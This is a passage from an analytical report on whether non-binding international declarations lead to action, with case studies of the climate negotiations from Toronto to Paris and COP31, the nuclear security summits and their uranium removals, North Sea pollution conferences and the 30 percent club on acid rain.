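| 2009 | Copenhagen Accord | Non-binding | Warming below 2°C, national pledges for 2020 |
| 2010 | Cancún Agreements | Conference decisions, pledges still non-binding | The same pledges, with reporting and review |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | Binding treaty, non-binding national targets | Warming well below 2°C, with efforts to stay within 1.5°C |

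### From Toronto to Kyoto

The Toronto target came from more than 300 scientists, officials and campaigners, and no government had agreed to it. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about a third between 1988 and 2005.

At Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, ministers from more than sixty countries discussed a promise to freeze emissions by 2000. The United States, Japan and others resisted, so the ministers recorded the date only as the view of "many" industrialised countries. The 1992 climate convention used the same date. President George H. W. Bush refused to sign a treaty with a binding target, and negotiators turned the freeze into an "aim" of returning to 1990 levels. The US Senate approved the convention within months.

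Developed countries as a group met that aim, mostly because the former communist economies had collapsed. The group's combined emissions in 2000 were about 3% below the 1990 level, with emissions in the former communist countries down by more than a third. Emissions rose by about 8% in the remaining developed countries, and by about 14% in the United States. Britain and Germany did cut theirs, helped by a switch from coal to gas and by the closure of East German factories. Few governments seem to have changed policy because of the convention.

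The convention's parties held their first conference in Berlin in 1995, decided that the aim was inadequate, and gave themselves until 1997 to negotiate numerical limits. They met the deadline, so the Berlin Mandate is a fairly clear case of a conference decision that led to binding rules. But the mandate also ruled out new commitments for developing countries, and in July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that limited American emissions without also committing developing countries over the same period.

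The Kyoto Protocol, which negotiators finished that December, did that. It limited US emissions to 7% below their 1990 level. President Bill Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The lawyer Daniel Bodansky, in Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* (2015), attributes the American refusal partly to the binding targets, because the Senate would never have consented to them. The protocol took effect only in 2005, after Russia ratified it.

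### What Kyoto changed

Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found that all 36 countries that took full part in the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period met their obligations, though nine emitted more than their limits and had to use credits to cover the difference. Compliance alone makes Kyoto look more successful than it was, because some of the limits required no cuts in emissions. Russia promised not to exceed its 1990 emissions when its actual emissions were already far lower.

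Estimates of the Kyoto Protocol's effectiveness disagree. The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr compared countries that had emissions limits with countries that did not. To reduce the selection effect, they used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would accept limits. They reasoned that governments that like international agreements tend to join both, while joining a court should not affect emissions. They found that Kyoto cut domestic emissions in countries with limits by about 7% but did not change their carbon footprints, which include emissions from making imported goods. For example, a country can cut its own emissions by closing a steelworks and importing steel, but making that steel still produces emissions abroad.

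Two later studies used synthetic control, which compares each committed country with a weighted average of other countries whose earlier emissions followed the same path. Nada Maamoun again estimated a reduction of about 7%, while Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler found very little evidence of any effect among the major emitters. The committed countries probably cut their own emissions slightly, with imports offsetting some or all of the cut.

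Kyoto also had a penalty. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess, plus another 30%, in the following period. But a country could avoid the penalty by refusing a limit for that period or by leaving the protocol. Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, announced its withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later, before anyone could find it in breach. Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in the protocol but declined new limits. The remaining countries agreed on a second period, from 2013 to 2020, in an amendment that took effect on 31 December 2020, the period's last day.

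### The turn at Copenhagen

Governments had meant to agree a successor to the Kyoto Protocol at Copenhagen in December 2009. President Barack Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the Copenhagen Accord, a three-page political text, in the final hours, after a larger group of about 25 countries had worked on a draft. Conference decisions need consensus, and a few governments, including those of Bolivia, Venezuela and Sudan, objected. The conference could therefore only "take note" of the accord, which gave it a weaker status than even an ordinary conference decision.

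The Copenhagen Accord invited developed countries to submit emissions targets for 2020, and developing countries to submit planned actions, by the end of January 2010. Fifty-five countries, which accounted for 78% of world emissions from energy use, did so in time. They included China and India, which had refused international targets for two decades. By contrast, the second Kyoto period covered about 15% of world emissions. Bodansky argues that far fewer countries would have made pledges at Copenhagen if the pledges had been legally binding.

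A year later, in Cancún, the parties wrote the pledges into official conference documents and added regular reports and reviews. Only Bolivia objected, and the chair overruled it.

Bodansky describes an agreement's effectiveness as the product of its ambition, participation and compliance. A rough calculation shows why accepting a non-binding text in exchange for wider participation might have been worthwhile. A binding agreement that covers 15% of world emissions, requires cuts of 20% from the level otherwise expected, and achieves perfect compliance would lower world emissions by 0.15 × 0.20 × 1, or 3%. A non-binding agreement that covers 80% of emissions and sets cuts of 10%, of which countries deliver half, would lower them by 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.5, or 4%. The non-binding agreement does better as long as countries deliver more than about 38% of the cuts they promised.

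The shares of emissions are realistic, but the sizes of the cuts are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If countries pledge only what they were going to do anyway, the cut is 0% instead of 10%, and wide participation does nothing to reduce emissions.

### Did countries keep their 2020 pledges?

Many countries met the 2020 emissions targets they had pledged under the Copenhagen Accord. The European Union promised to cut emissions to 20% below the 1990 level and had reached about 24% by 2019, before the pandemic. It also had its own binding laws to meet the target, so the accord explains little of the reduction. The United States promised 17% below the 2005 level. It had managed about 13% by 2019 and passed the target in 2020 only because the pandemic shut down much of its economy.

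China promised to cut its emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45% from 2005, and cut them by about 48%. Its total emissions still grew by more than any other country's. Its economy grew to 3.3 times its former size over the same period, so total emissions rose by roughly 70% (3.3 × 0.52 = 1.7).

Other governments missed their targets or changed them. Canada pledged the same 17% cut as the United States but had cut its emissions by only a percent or two by 2019. Japan promised to cut emissions to 25% below the 1990 level but, after the Fukushima nuclear accident, adopted a target that allowed them to rise slightly above that level. UNEP projected in 2019 that the G20 countries would together beat their 2020 pledges by about a billion tonnes a year, although six of them, including the United States and Canada, were likely to miss or might miss theirs. Developed countries promised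 developing ones $100 billion a year by 2020 but did not reach that sum until 2022.

Overall, governments kept these non-binding pledges about as well as they had kept Kyoto's binding limits. In both cases, the countries that found this easiest had often promised the least.

### A binding treaty with non-binding targets

In Durban in 2011, governments agreed to negotiate "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force". As Lawrence and Wong (2017) explain in *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement*, India insisted on the last phrase, which seemed to leave room for a non-binding outcome. The European Union, small island states and many African countries wanted binding targets. The United States could accept only an agreement that the president could join without the Senate, which ruled out binding targets. Japan, China and eventually India also came to support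 a binding core agreement with national targets outside it.

The Paris Agreement follows that design. Each country must prepare and communicate a national target and submit a new one every five years. It must also pursue domestic measures aimed at the target and report on its progress, and experts review the reports. It does not have to reach the target, which the treaty describes only as something it "intends to achieve". If it fails, a committee can offer help but cannot punish it. In the laboratory, this approach, called pledge and review, raised players' promises more than their contributions.

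The negotiators took the wording seriously. The final draft of the Paris Agreement stated that developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. A few hours before the vote, American lawyers noticed that this would create a legal duty, and the organisers changed the word to "should", treating the change as the correction of a typing error.

The best argument for this form is participation. Even Lawrence and Wong, who are critical of it, think the United States would very likely not have joined a treaty with binding targets. Paris took effect in less than eleven months, compared with more than seven years for Kyoto, and almost every country joined. Governments can also raise their targets without a new round of ratifications. Bodansky adds that with binding targets, a government might promise more if it trusts others to be bound too, or less if it worries about being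 locked in.

Lawrence and Wong argue, however, that the non-binding targets weakened compliance and effectiveness. Countries can submit targets too vague for anyone to hold them to, and a target that no legislature has approved may have little support at home. They point out that governments have used binding duties where they were serious about changing behaviour, as in ozone, trade and arms control. But this could be a selection effect, with governments accepting binding duties only where they already have the political will. Canada's exit from Kyoto also suggests that a binding target does not constrain a government that no longer wants to meet it.

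Putting the targets inside a treaty preserves some of the advantages of legal form that Bodansky lists, including use by courts. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that governments' Paris targets must reflect their highest possible ambition and that governments must make serious efforts to achieve them. The opinion is not binding, but national courts may follow it, as Guzman and Meyer's account of international common law would predict. The court could draw on treaty wording, which the Copenhagen Accord would not have provided.

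Lawrence and Wong suggested hardening the targets further through either a conference decision or a declaration by a group of willing countries. They did not consider amending the treaty because they thought it politically unrealistic. Nobody can rerun Paris with a different legal form, and Bodansky concludes that the question has no definitive answer.

### How much has projected warming fallen?

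Each year, UNEP estimates how warm the world will be by 2100, both if governments keep all their pledges and if they only continue their current policies. The figures below for the first two editions come from *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), and those for the latest come from *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

| Edition | If countries keep all pledges | On current policies |
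|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

Much of the apparent progress in 2025 had little to do with new pledges. Changes in method accounted for 0.1°C, and UNEP expected the US withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. Projected warming under the pledges then rose in 2026, and UNEP attributed the rise to the withdrawal and to revised figures for past emissions.

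The longer trend is better. Countries have deepened their pledges since 2015, when UNEP estimated that the first Paris pledges would lead to about 3 to 3.5°C of warming. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), which diplomats drafted at the 2026 climate conference but never adopted, makes a more flattering comparison. It cites the drop from more than 4°C "according to some projections" before Paris to about 2.6°C now as evidence that the agreement is working. The 2.6°C figure assumes that every country keeps its promises. Current policies lead to 2.8°C, which is the fairer figure to compare with a forecast of what would have happened without the agreement.

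The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. According to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025), UNEP credited Paris in 2025 with a key role in lowering the projections and encouraging renewable energy. UNEP notes, in a summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), that since 2015 solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels more slowly than analysts expected. UNEP also sees evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. However, German subsidies and Chinese factories had made solar panels much cheaper before Paris, and would probably have kept doing so without it. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that world emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that. The slowdown is encouraging, but the pandemic and slower growth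 in China must explain part of it. Over the past decade, emissions fell in 63 countries and rose in 124.

The small difference between the two 2026 projections suggests that weak targets are a bigger problem than their legal form. Even if a court could force every country to meet its current target, the world would be only about 0.2°C cooler in 2100. To keep peak warming below about 1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by the end of the century, governments would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Their pledges add up to a cut of 11 to 15%, so full compliance would deliver a quarter to a third of the reduction needed.

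Countries also seem more likely to comply with targets that demand less of them, as Downs and colleagues would expect. In a summary of the report, the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) notes that many countries need stronger policies to meet their targets, while those on track have mostly set targets much weaker than their current trends would achieve. The Paris rule that each new target must go beyond the last does little to fix this, because a country can strengthen a very weak target and still promise less than it is going to do anyway.

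### Preparation or delay?

The early declarations have specific links to the later treaties. The Toronto participants asked for a convention, which later took its 2000 date from Noordwijk, and Berlin set the deadline for Kyoto. Lawrence and Wong trace the national targets of Paris to the Copenhagen Accord. The link from Copenhagen to Paris is the most convincing, because China and India had long opposed international targets for themselves, then tried national targets without a treaty before accepting them in one.

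Non-binding texts were not mainly to blame for the delay between Toronto and Paris. On the more critical reading, governments wasted those 27 years and ended with a weak treaty. World emissions grew 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015, a total rise of about half, and UNEP now considers it unavoidable that warming will pass 1.5°C. But in 1992 the realistic alternative to a non-binding aim was a treaty without the United States. From 1995 to 2009 governments followed the binding route that critics recommend, and it produced a protocol that covered a shrinking share of the world's emissions.

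A stronger complaint is that seeking a text everyone could accept kept a smaller group of countries from going further and using trade to bring in the rest, as governments had done to protect the ozone layer. The European Union did not begin charging importers for the carbon emitted in making steel, cement and a few other goods until 2026. Such a group would have struggled in the 1990s, though, because clean alternatives to coal and oil were still expensive.

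The temperature goals may also have done little by themselves. Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025), in *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, searched nearly 700 environmental agreements for goals that were specific, ambitious and not legally binding, and found them in 80 treaties, which belonged to eight groups of related agreements. They then asked whether governments had set up ways to measure progress and made costly changes they would not otherwise have made. Goals could have contributed in only two groups, on ozone and on acid rain in Europe, and even there they seem mainly to have encouraged governments that already wanted to act.

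This fits the Helsinki Declaration on CFCs, where the leading governments had decided beforehand. It is weaker evidence about Paris as a whole, because Paris combines its temperature goal with national targets, reports and reviews. Benveniste and colleagues accept that Paris could be an exception, but in January 2025 they were already calling the 1.5°C goal probably infeasible.

### After the American exits

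The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Donald Trump announced the first exit in 2017, but no party could give notice until the treaty had been in force for three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. The United States left in November 2020, and President Joe Biden rejoined within three months. Lawrence and Wong describe the waiting period as an attempt to "Trump proof" the agreement, although the 1992 convention has almost the same clause. The three-year wait had expired by 2025, so Trump could give notice that January, and the United States was out a year later.

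Presidents used executive power to take the United States into and out of Paris without a Senate vote. In January 2026 Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 convention, which could matter more in the long run. Only parties to the convention can join Paris, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first, and American lawyers disagree about whether that would require another Senate vote.

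No other country followed the United States when it first left the Paris Agreement. The second exit has had a visible but limited effect. The UNEP report's lead author, Anne Olhoff, told the Associated Press that the change in American policy will probably add 0.1°C to warming by 2100. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, as demand for electricity grew and coal use recovered. The other major economies reduced their emissions or slowed emissions growth.

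Countries have kept taking part in the Paris procedures, though often late. New targets were due in February 2025, and only thirteen parties met the deadline, even though submitting a target is one of the agreement's few legal requirements. By 18 November 2026, 167 had submitted one. The first progress reports under the current rules were due at the end of 2024. Almost two years later, 140 parties had filed theirs, according to the UNFCCC draft.

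New agreements have become harder to reach. The United States sent no official delegation to the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil. The other countries agreed to seek to triple funding for climate adaptation by 2035, but they did not agree on a plan for moving away from fossil fuels. Brazil then took up that plan as a voluntary project. The 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, was the longest ever and ended without its main political text. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which had no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels.

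In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the European Union for threatening to walk out, and write that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its faults. They wrote for the Third World Network, a campaign group that usually supports developing countries' positions, but the two accounts agree on the main facts.

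The loss of the pact matters less than it might seem, because countries can set targets and report on them without a new consensus each year. Governments still adopted decisions under 36 headings, according to the Turkish state broadcaster's report *COP31'de 36 başlıkta somut kararlar alındı* (TRT Haber), though Carbon Brief calls several of them limited or procedural. The parties also failed to agree on guidance about what national targets should contain, and moved the item to the next conference. This failure drew less notice but could do more harm, because without guidance countries can go on describing their targets in ways that are hard to compare.

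Outside the negotiations, some governments are going further. Around 80 countries signed up in Antalya to a goal for electricity to supply 35% of the world's final energy use by 2035, and a growing group supports plans to move away from fossil fuels. The formal process may not be able to incorporate these pledges the way it did those from Copenhagen. According to Chatterjee and Kung, some developing countries warned that they would block any main text that mentioned voluntary initiatives.

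## The nuclear security summits

In April 2010, Barack Obama hosted leaders and officials from 46 other countries in Washington and asked them for voluntary promises to help stop terrorists from stealing the material for a nuclear bomb. The participants met again in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016.

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium separated from used reactor fuel. Terrorists could not build the large industrial plant needed to produce either material, but a group that stole enough could make a crude device. Laura Holgate, who helped prepare the summits for the United States, therefore argues in an essay for Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2018) that the most effective defence is to keep terrorists away from the material. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had supplied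 HEU to research reactors in friendly countries, and at one point more than 50 countries held material usable in a weapon.

Voluntary promises suit nuclear security much better than they suit climate change. William Tobey, who helped run American programmes in this field until 2009, points out in *Descending From the Summit* (2016) that a country that guards its own material better becomes somewhat safer even if no other country does the same, and that it loses little by going first. The usual obstacles were complacency and slow bureaucracies, which a leader can do something about. The summits therefore mainly test whether non-binding promises can speed up work that few governments oppose.

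### House gifts and gift baskets

Each summit ended with a communiqué that every participant had to accept, so the text was cautious and full of caveats. The organisers got around this by asking each leader to bring a "house gift", a specific action the country would take or had just taken. A government might send uranium back to the country that supplied it, ratify a treaty or open a training centre. From 2012, groups of countries also made joint promises, known as "gift baskets", which did not need everyone's consent. *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016) reports that some gift baskets had only three signatories and others as many as 35.

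Governments then wrote progress reports for the next summit. At first they objected to reporting on promises that were not binding, and they rejected a standard template. More than 90% of participants nevertheless reported in 2012 and again in 2014, each in its own format. Gary Samore, who managed the summits during Obama's first term, thought their main value was as an "action forcing event", because leaders wanted to arrive with something to announce. (The AI summits rely on announcements at each meeting in a similar way.)

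Governments seem to have kept most of these promises. Cann and colleagues count 60 house gifts in 2010 and say countries had delivered more than 90% of them by the Seoul summit. *The Nuclear Security Summits* (White House, 2016) gives a lower figure for the first three summits together, reporting that countries had carried out over three-quarters of their more than 260 national commitments by March 2016.

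These percentages are hard to interpret, partly because a house gift could be something a country had already finished. There was also no agreed way to count commitments. The White House figures add up to about 350 national commitments over the four summits, while Kutchesfahani and colleagues count more than 935.

A country could also meet most of the summits' goals and still have weak security. Belgium ratified the main treaty, invited an advisory team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to review its nuclear security, and signed several gift baskets. According to Tobey, it moved to put armed guards at its nuclear sites only after the Paris terrorist attacks of November 2015. In the United States, an 82-year-old nun and two other people got through several barriers around the country's main HEU store in 2012, two years after the first summit.

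### Who removed the uranium?

The most important result was that some countries gave up all their highly enriched uranium. Cann and colleagues list ten that did so between April 2010 and January 2016, and say that the number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 32 to 24. Tobey, who covers the whole period of the summits, counts thirteen countries and Taiwan.

Ukraine is probably the best example of a lasting result from the summits. At the 2010 summit it promised to give up its highly enriched uranium, enough for about four bombs, and the last of it was removed in 2012. Two years later Russia seized Crimea and war began in eastern Ukraine. If the uranium had still been there, guarding it would have become much harder.

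However, the United States had been paying for this kind of work since 1991, when Congress created a programme to secure weapons and nuclear material in the former Soviet Union. Later administrations extended it to other countries. By the end of 2008, according to Tobey, American programmes had moved nearly two tonnes of weapons-usable material to secure storage, improved security at 148 Russian nuclear sites, and helped convert 52 research reactors to uranium unsuitable for weapons. Russia had also diluted nearly 400 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for sale to the United States as reactor fuel. By comparison, estimates of the material that countries removed or eliminated during the summit years range from 1.5 tonnes to a little over three.

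Two other facts suggest that the summits deserve only part of the credit. Four of the ten countries that Cann and colleagues list (Austria, Jamaica, Serbia and Uzbekistan) never took part in a summit, so no house gift can explain what they did. And the pace of reactor conversions halved, from 18 in the five years before 2009 to 9 in the next five. (Some of the remaining reactors were technically harder to convert, and more reactors closed altogether.)

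The summits did help finish projects already under way. Tobey writes that many removals and conversions were ready in 2010 but lacked final approval, mostly for bureaucratic reasons, and that each new summit gave officials a deadline. The White House claims only that the progress "would almost certainly not all have transpired" without the summits, which seems right. Most of the material would probably have been removed eventually, but removing it sooner matters a lot because thieves could strike in any year.

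The summits did not protect the budget for this work. Weeks before the last summit, Obama asked Congress to cut funding for nuclear security cooperation by 24%. The administration argued that many projects were complete and that work in Russia had ended, but 74 civilian research reactors were still using highly enriched uranium.

### The amendment to the nuclear material convention

The summits' supporters also credit them with bringing a binding agreement into force. The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material required states to protect civilian material during international transport. In 2005 its parties agreed on an amendment that also covers material in use or storage within a country and deals with sabotage of nuclear plants. Two-thirds of the parties had to ratify the amendment before it could take effect. By the end of March 2010, 34 states had ratified it, and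 the total reached the required 102 on 8 April 2016, a week after the last summit.

The White House fact sheet credits the summit era with over 80 new ratifications "since 2009". That figure includes eleven from 2009, before the first summit. The table shows how many states ratified each year, using the dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*.

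| Year | States ratifying | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2006 | 6 | 6 |
| 2007 | 7 | 13 |
| 2008 | 9 | 22 |
| 2009 | 11 | 33 |
| 2010 | 12 | 45 |
| 2011 | 7 | 52 |
| 2012 | 9 | 61 |
| 2013 | 10 | 71 |
| 2014 | 12 | 83 |
| 2015 | 7 | 90 |
| 2016, to 8 April | 12 | 102 |

The pace of ratification was rising before the first summit and then roughly levelled off. An average of 9 states ratified each year from 2007 to 2009, with 11 in 2009 alone. The total was 35 just before the first summit and 102 six years later. It would have reached about 89 at 9 ratifications a year, or 101 at 11 a year. By this rough method, the summits added either about a dozen ratifications or almost none, depending on which earlier rate would have continued without them.

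That estimate may be too low. Nine of the eleven ratifications in 2009 came after Obama announced the first summit in a speech in Prague, so the announcement may already have had some effect. Treaty ratifications also tend to slow once the keenest governments have joined, but these did not.

Comparing participants with other countries does not show whether the summits led countries to ratify the amendment either. Of the 35 participants that had not ratified by the end of March 2010, 29 did so by April 2016, compared with a little under half of the convention's other parties. But participants were already about twice as likely to have ratified before the summits began (18 of 53, against 16 of roughly 100). Many of the countries Obama invited had nuclear industries, which gave them more reason to care about the amendment.

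The last summit clearly affected when states ratified. Eleven did so between 11 March and 8 April 2016, including Pakistan, a week before the leaders met. Eight of the eleven, among them Paraguay and the Marshall Islands, had never taken part in a summit. Those eight seem to have ratified more because of a diplomatic push to reach 102 ratifications than because their leaders wanted to have something to announce at the summit. No participant ratified in the three months before the 2014 summit.

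The United States had proposed the amendment but did not ratify it until July 2015, because the necessary legislation had been stuck in Congress for years (Roth, 2016, *A Step Forward for the International Nuclear Security Regime*).

Governments had negotiated the amendment five years before the first summit, so the non-binding process at most helped bring an existing treaty into force. The treaty is also fairly weak. Roth notes that it sets no specific standards for physical protection, and Belgium stated when it ratified that the amendment's "fundamental principles" do not in themselves create legal obligations. The amendment does not cover military stocks, which, according to Tobey, make up about 83% of the world's HEU and plutonium.

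### A joint promise that others could join

The most demanding text from the summits was probably a non-binding joint pledge, or "gift basket", on strengthening nuclear security, which 35 countries signed at The Hague in 2014. They promised to meet the intent of the IAEA's voluntary security recommendations and to implement them through national rules. They also agreed to assess themselves regularly, invite reviews by foreign experts, and ensure that the people in charge of security were "demonstrably competent". Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, called the pledge "the closest thing we have to international standards".

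The White House's *Update on Joint Statement on Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation* reports that in October 2014 the Dutch government sent the text to the IAEA on behalf of the signatories and asked the agency to circulate it to all its members. The IAEA published it as an information circular, INFCIRC/869. Publication established the text outside the summits and allowed any IAEA member to sign up, though the promise remained non-binding. Jordan was the first to join this way, in November 2015. China and India followed in 2016, a significant gain because neither had signed a gift basket before.

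The gift basket was a route from a non-binding promise to domestic law. A country that writes the IAEA's guidance into its regulations makes it binding on its own nuclear operators without negotiating a treaty. Kutchesfahani and colleagues counted nearly three dozen countries that passed or updated nuclear security laws during the summit years. But some had other reasons to do so, including the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, so it is unclear from the count how many of the laws the gift basket caused.

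Few countries joined after the summits ended. Holgate writes that at an IAEA conference in December 2016, American diplomats repeatedly pressed important countries to join, with little success. Switzerland joined in 2020, according to the IAEA.

### After the leaders stopped meeting

Cooperation was already weakening before the last summit, in 2016. Russia, which holds more nuclear weapons and weapons-usable material than any other country, refused to attend. Its foreign ministry complained that the organisers suppressed dissent and interfered in the work of international bodies, and said the meetings' political agenda was exhausted. Relations had also collapsed after Russia seized Crimea, and Tobey suggests that the summits' close association with Obama, an advantage at first, had become a liability. The summit went ahead without Russia, but nuclear security cooperation inside Russia had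 virtually ended by then.

The leaders who did attend tried to hand the work over to existing organisations. They adopted action plans for five of them, including the IAEA, the United Nations and Interpol, with 137 specific commitments in all. Forty countries also created a Nuclear Security Contact Group so that the officials who had prepared the summits would keep meeting at least once a year. It was open to countries that had never attended a summit. Canada chaired it first, followed by Jordan.

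The contact group kept officials in touch but could not replace the leaders' deadlines. Participants made nearly 90 new national promises in 2016 but had no later summit at which to report on them. Less than two years later, Holgate wrote that momentum had slowed and that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had pledged.

The IAEA's ministerial conferences were the most obvious successor. The first, in 2013, drew 125 countries and produced a declaration by consensus, according to the Arms Control Association's *Recalibrating the Path to Nuclear Security*. American officials hoped that ministers would bring national pledges, known as "house gifts", to the next one, in December 2016, but most did not. Holgate does not blame the larger membership, because the countries arguing over money, military material and disarmament had mostly been active in the summits.

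Ministers agreed on another declaration in 2020. In May 2024 they could not agree on one because Iran objected (Davenport 2024, *States Discuss Nuclear Security at IAEA*). The conference's co-presidents issued their own statement instead and asked countries whether they supported it (IAEA, *ICONS 2024 Co-Presidents' Report*). A gift basket works in much the same way, since one country's objection cannot stop the rest from signing.

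The amendment has held up better than the conferences. Another 35 states have ratified it since it reached 102, most recently Mongolia in April 2025. The 35 include Brazil, South Africa, Thailand and the Philippines, four of the six summit participants that had not ratified it by then. The amendment also required its parties to hold a review conference, which they did in 2022, and a majority of them can call for more. The next is due in April 2027, according to Energy Jobline (2025). These meetings do not depend on a president's personal interest, but they can do little to enforce a treaty with so few specific requirements.

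The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that campaigns for stronger nuclear security, publishes an index that scores countries on how well they protect nuclear material and facilities. Scores improved substantially between 2012 and 2018, then progress slowed. Neakrase, introducing the 2020 edition, linked the slowdown to the end of the summits. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but countries may also have run out of easy improvements. NTI is also not a neutral judge, because it hosted meetings where officials prepared for the summits.

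In the 2023 edition, the median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points, its first decline since the index began, according to NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security*. NTI's *What the data shows* reports larger declines for the two largest nuclear powers in the 2026 edition. Russia's score fell by 7 points in three years and the American score by 10, the largest drop for any country between editions. NTI attributes both declines to the suspension of international cooperation, growing stocks of weapons-usable material and weaker oversight. It also criticises three executive orders from 2025 for undermining the political independence of the American nuclear regulator. The end of the summits can explain little of these declines.

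NTI's *What does nuclear security leadership look like?* adds that a new group of countries has begun to take the lead. The HEU removals have also lasted. A country that has given up its last HEU would need an enrichment plant or a willing supplier to replace it, so this step is much harder to reverse than a promise of better regulation.

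## Declarations on other subjects

Ozone, climate and nuclear security are not a representative sample of the subjects of summit declarations. Scholars study the ozone agreements largely because they worked and the climate conferences because so much depends on them, while the nuclear summits dealt with a problem that few governments had any reason to leave unsolved. The five cases below are also well known, so they cannot be used to estimate a success rate either, but they are more varied. They include a subject on which governments have issued declarations for 34 years without agreeing on a treaty, and a treaty that five members have just left.

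### The North Sea

In 1983 West Germany invited the other North Sea countries to a ministers' conference on pollution. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Ministerial Declarations* (1995) explains that some governments were unhappy with slow progress under the existing marine treaties, partly because those treaties covered a much wider area. The organisers wanted ministers to put pressure on the bodies that ran the existing treaties, not to make new agreements.

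In London in November 1987, ministers from the North Sea countries agreed to cut pollution from two sources by about 50% between 1985 and 1995. These were persistent toxic substances that reach the sea through rivers, and nitrogen and phosphorus, which feed algae that can use up the oxygen in the water. The ministers also promised to stop dumping industrial waste by the end of 1989 and burning waste at sea by the end of 1994.

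They soon made these promises firmer. In The Hague in 1990, they listed 36 toxic substances for the 50% target, set a 70% target for the most dangerous, including mercury and lead, and agreed to end incineration at sea three years earlier than planned. The managerial school would expect this kind of strengthening, which happened without new penalties.

*Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad, 2006) compares international norms on the North Sea, air pollution and fisheries subsidies. It confirms that governments agree on ambitious targets more easily in non-binding forums, but more because they can choose who takes part and which industries to cover than because they can skip ratification or worry less about the cost of complying. A few fairly rich neighbours could set targets for the North Sea without waiting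 for Spain, Portugal or Iceland, which belonged to the wider treaties.

By 1993 most of the governments expected to meet the phosphorus target but accepted that they would miss the nitrogen target, mainly because farms had not cut their nitrogen pollution enough. Both targets came from the same non-binding text, so legal form cannot explain the difference. Much of the phosphorus came from sewage and detergents, and towns could remove it at treatment works. Nitrogen washes off thousands of farms, and agriculture ministries defended the farmers. When Norway introduced a fertiliser tax in 1989, for example, officials had agreed on a rate of 50%, but the agricultural authorities bargained it down to a third of that.

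Binding rules followed in 1991, when the European Community adopted directives on urban sewage and on nitrates from farming. In 1992, governments replaced the old marine treaties with the OSPAR Convention, which covers the whole north-east Atlantic. The main deadlines in the sewage directive fell in 1998 or later, so it can explain little of the phosphorus cuts that governments already expected in 1993. The nitrates directive did not quickly solve the farm problem, even though the European Commission took governments to court to enforce it.

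*North Sea Pollution Control* (2012) concludes that the conferences, OSPAR and the EU each did a different and necessary job. This seems right, because the ministers supplied targets and urgency, while the treaty bodies and the EU supplied detailed rules that outlasted the conferences, which ended in 2006. Skjærseth and colleagues also find that, unless negotiators weaken the targets, binding rules are usually implemented better than non-binding ones because governments prepare them more thoroughly. They add that intrusive checks explain part of this advantage, and that governments can build such checks into non-binding arrangements too. The European river study found no effect from non-binding agreements that stood alone, but the North Sea ministers had existing treaties to work through.

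### Acid rain

Sulphur dioxide from one country's power stations can fall as acid rain in another and kill the fish in its lakes. In 1979 governments signed a framework convention on air pollution that contained no emission limits. In March 1984 ministers from ten countries, including Canada, West Germany and four Nordic states, met in Ottawa and promised to cut their sulphur emissions to 30% below the 1980 level by 1993. Eight more countries joined this "30 percent club" within months. In July 1985, 21 governments signed a binding protocol in Helsinki with the same percentage, base year and deadline.

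The treaty's central number therefore came from the declaration. The declaration also let willing governments commit publicly while Britain and the United States, which both refused to join, were still objecting. The political scientist Marc Levy called this "tote-board diplomacy", after the boards that display the betting at racecourses, because everyone could see which governments had signed up.

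For many members, though, the promise was easy to keep. France's emissions had already fallen by about half when it signed the protocol, because nuclear power stations were replacing ones that burned oil and coal. The Soviet Union could join because negotiators allowed each country to cut either its total emissions or just the pollution that crossed its borders. By 1993 the protocol's members had together cut their emissions by more than half, far beyond the target. Britain, which had refused the target, had also met it by cutting its emissions by about a third. Figures like these help explain why economists still disagree about whether the protocol had any effect.

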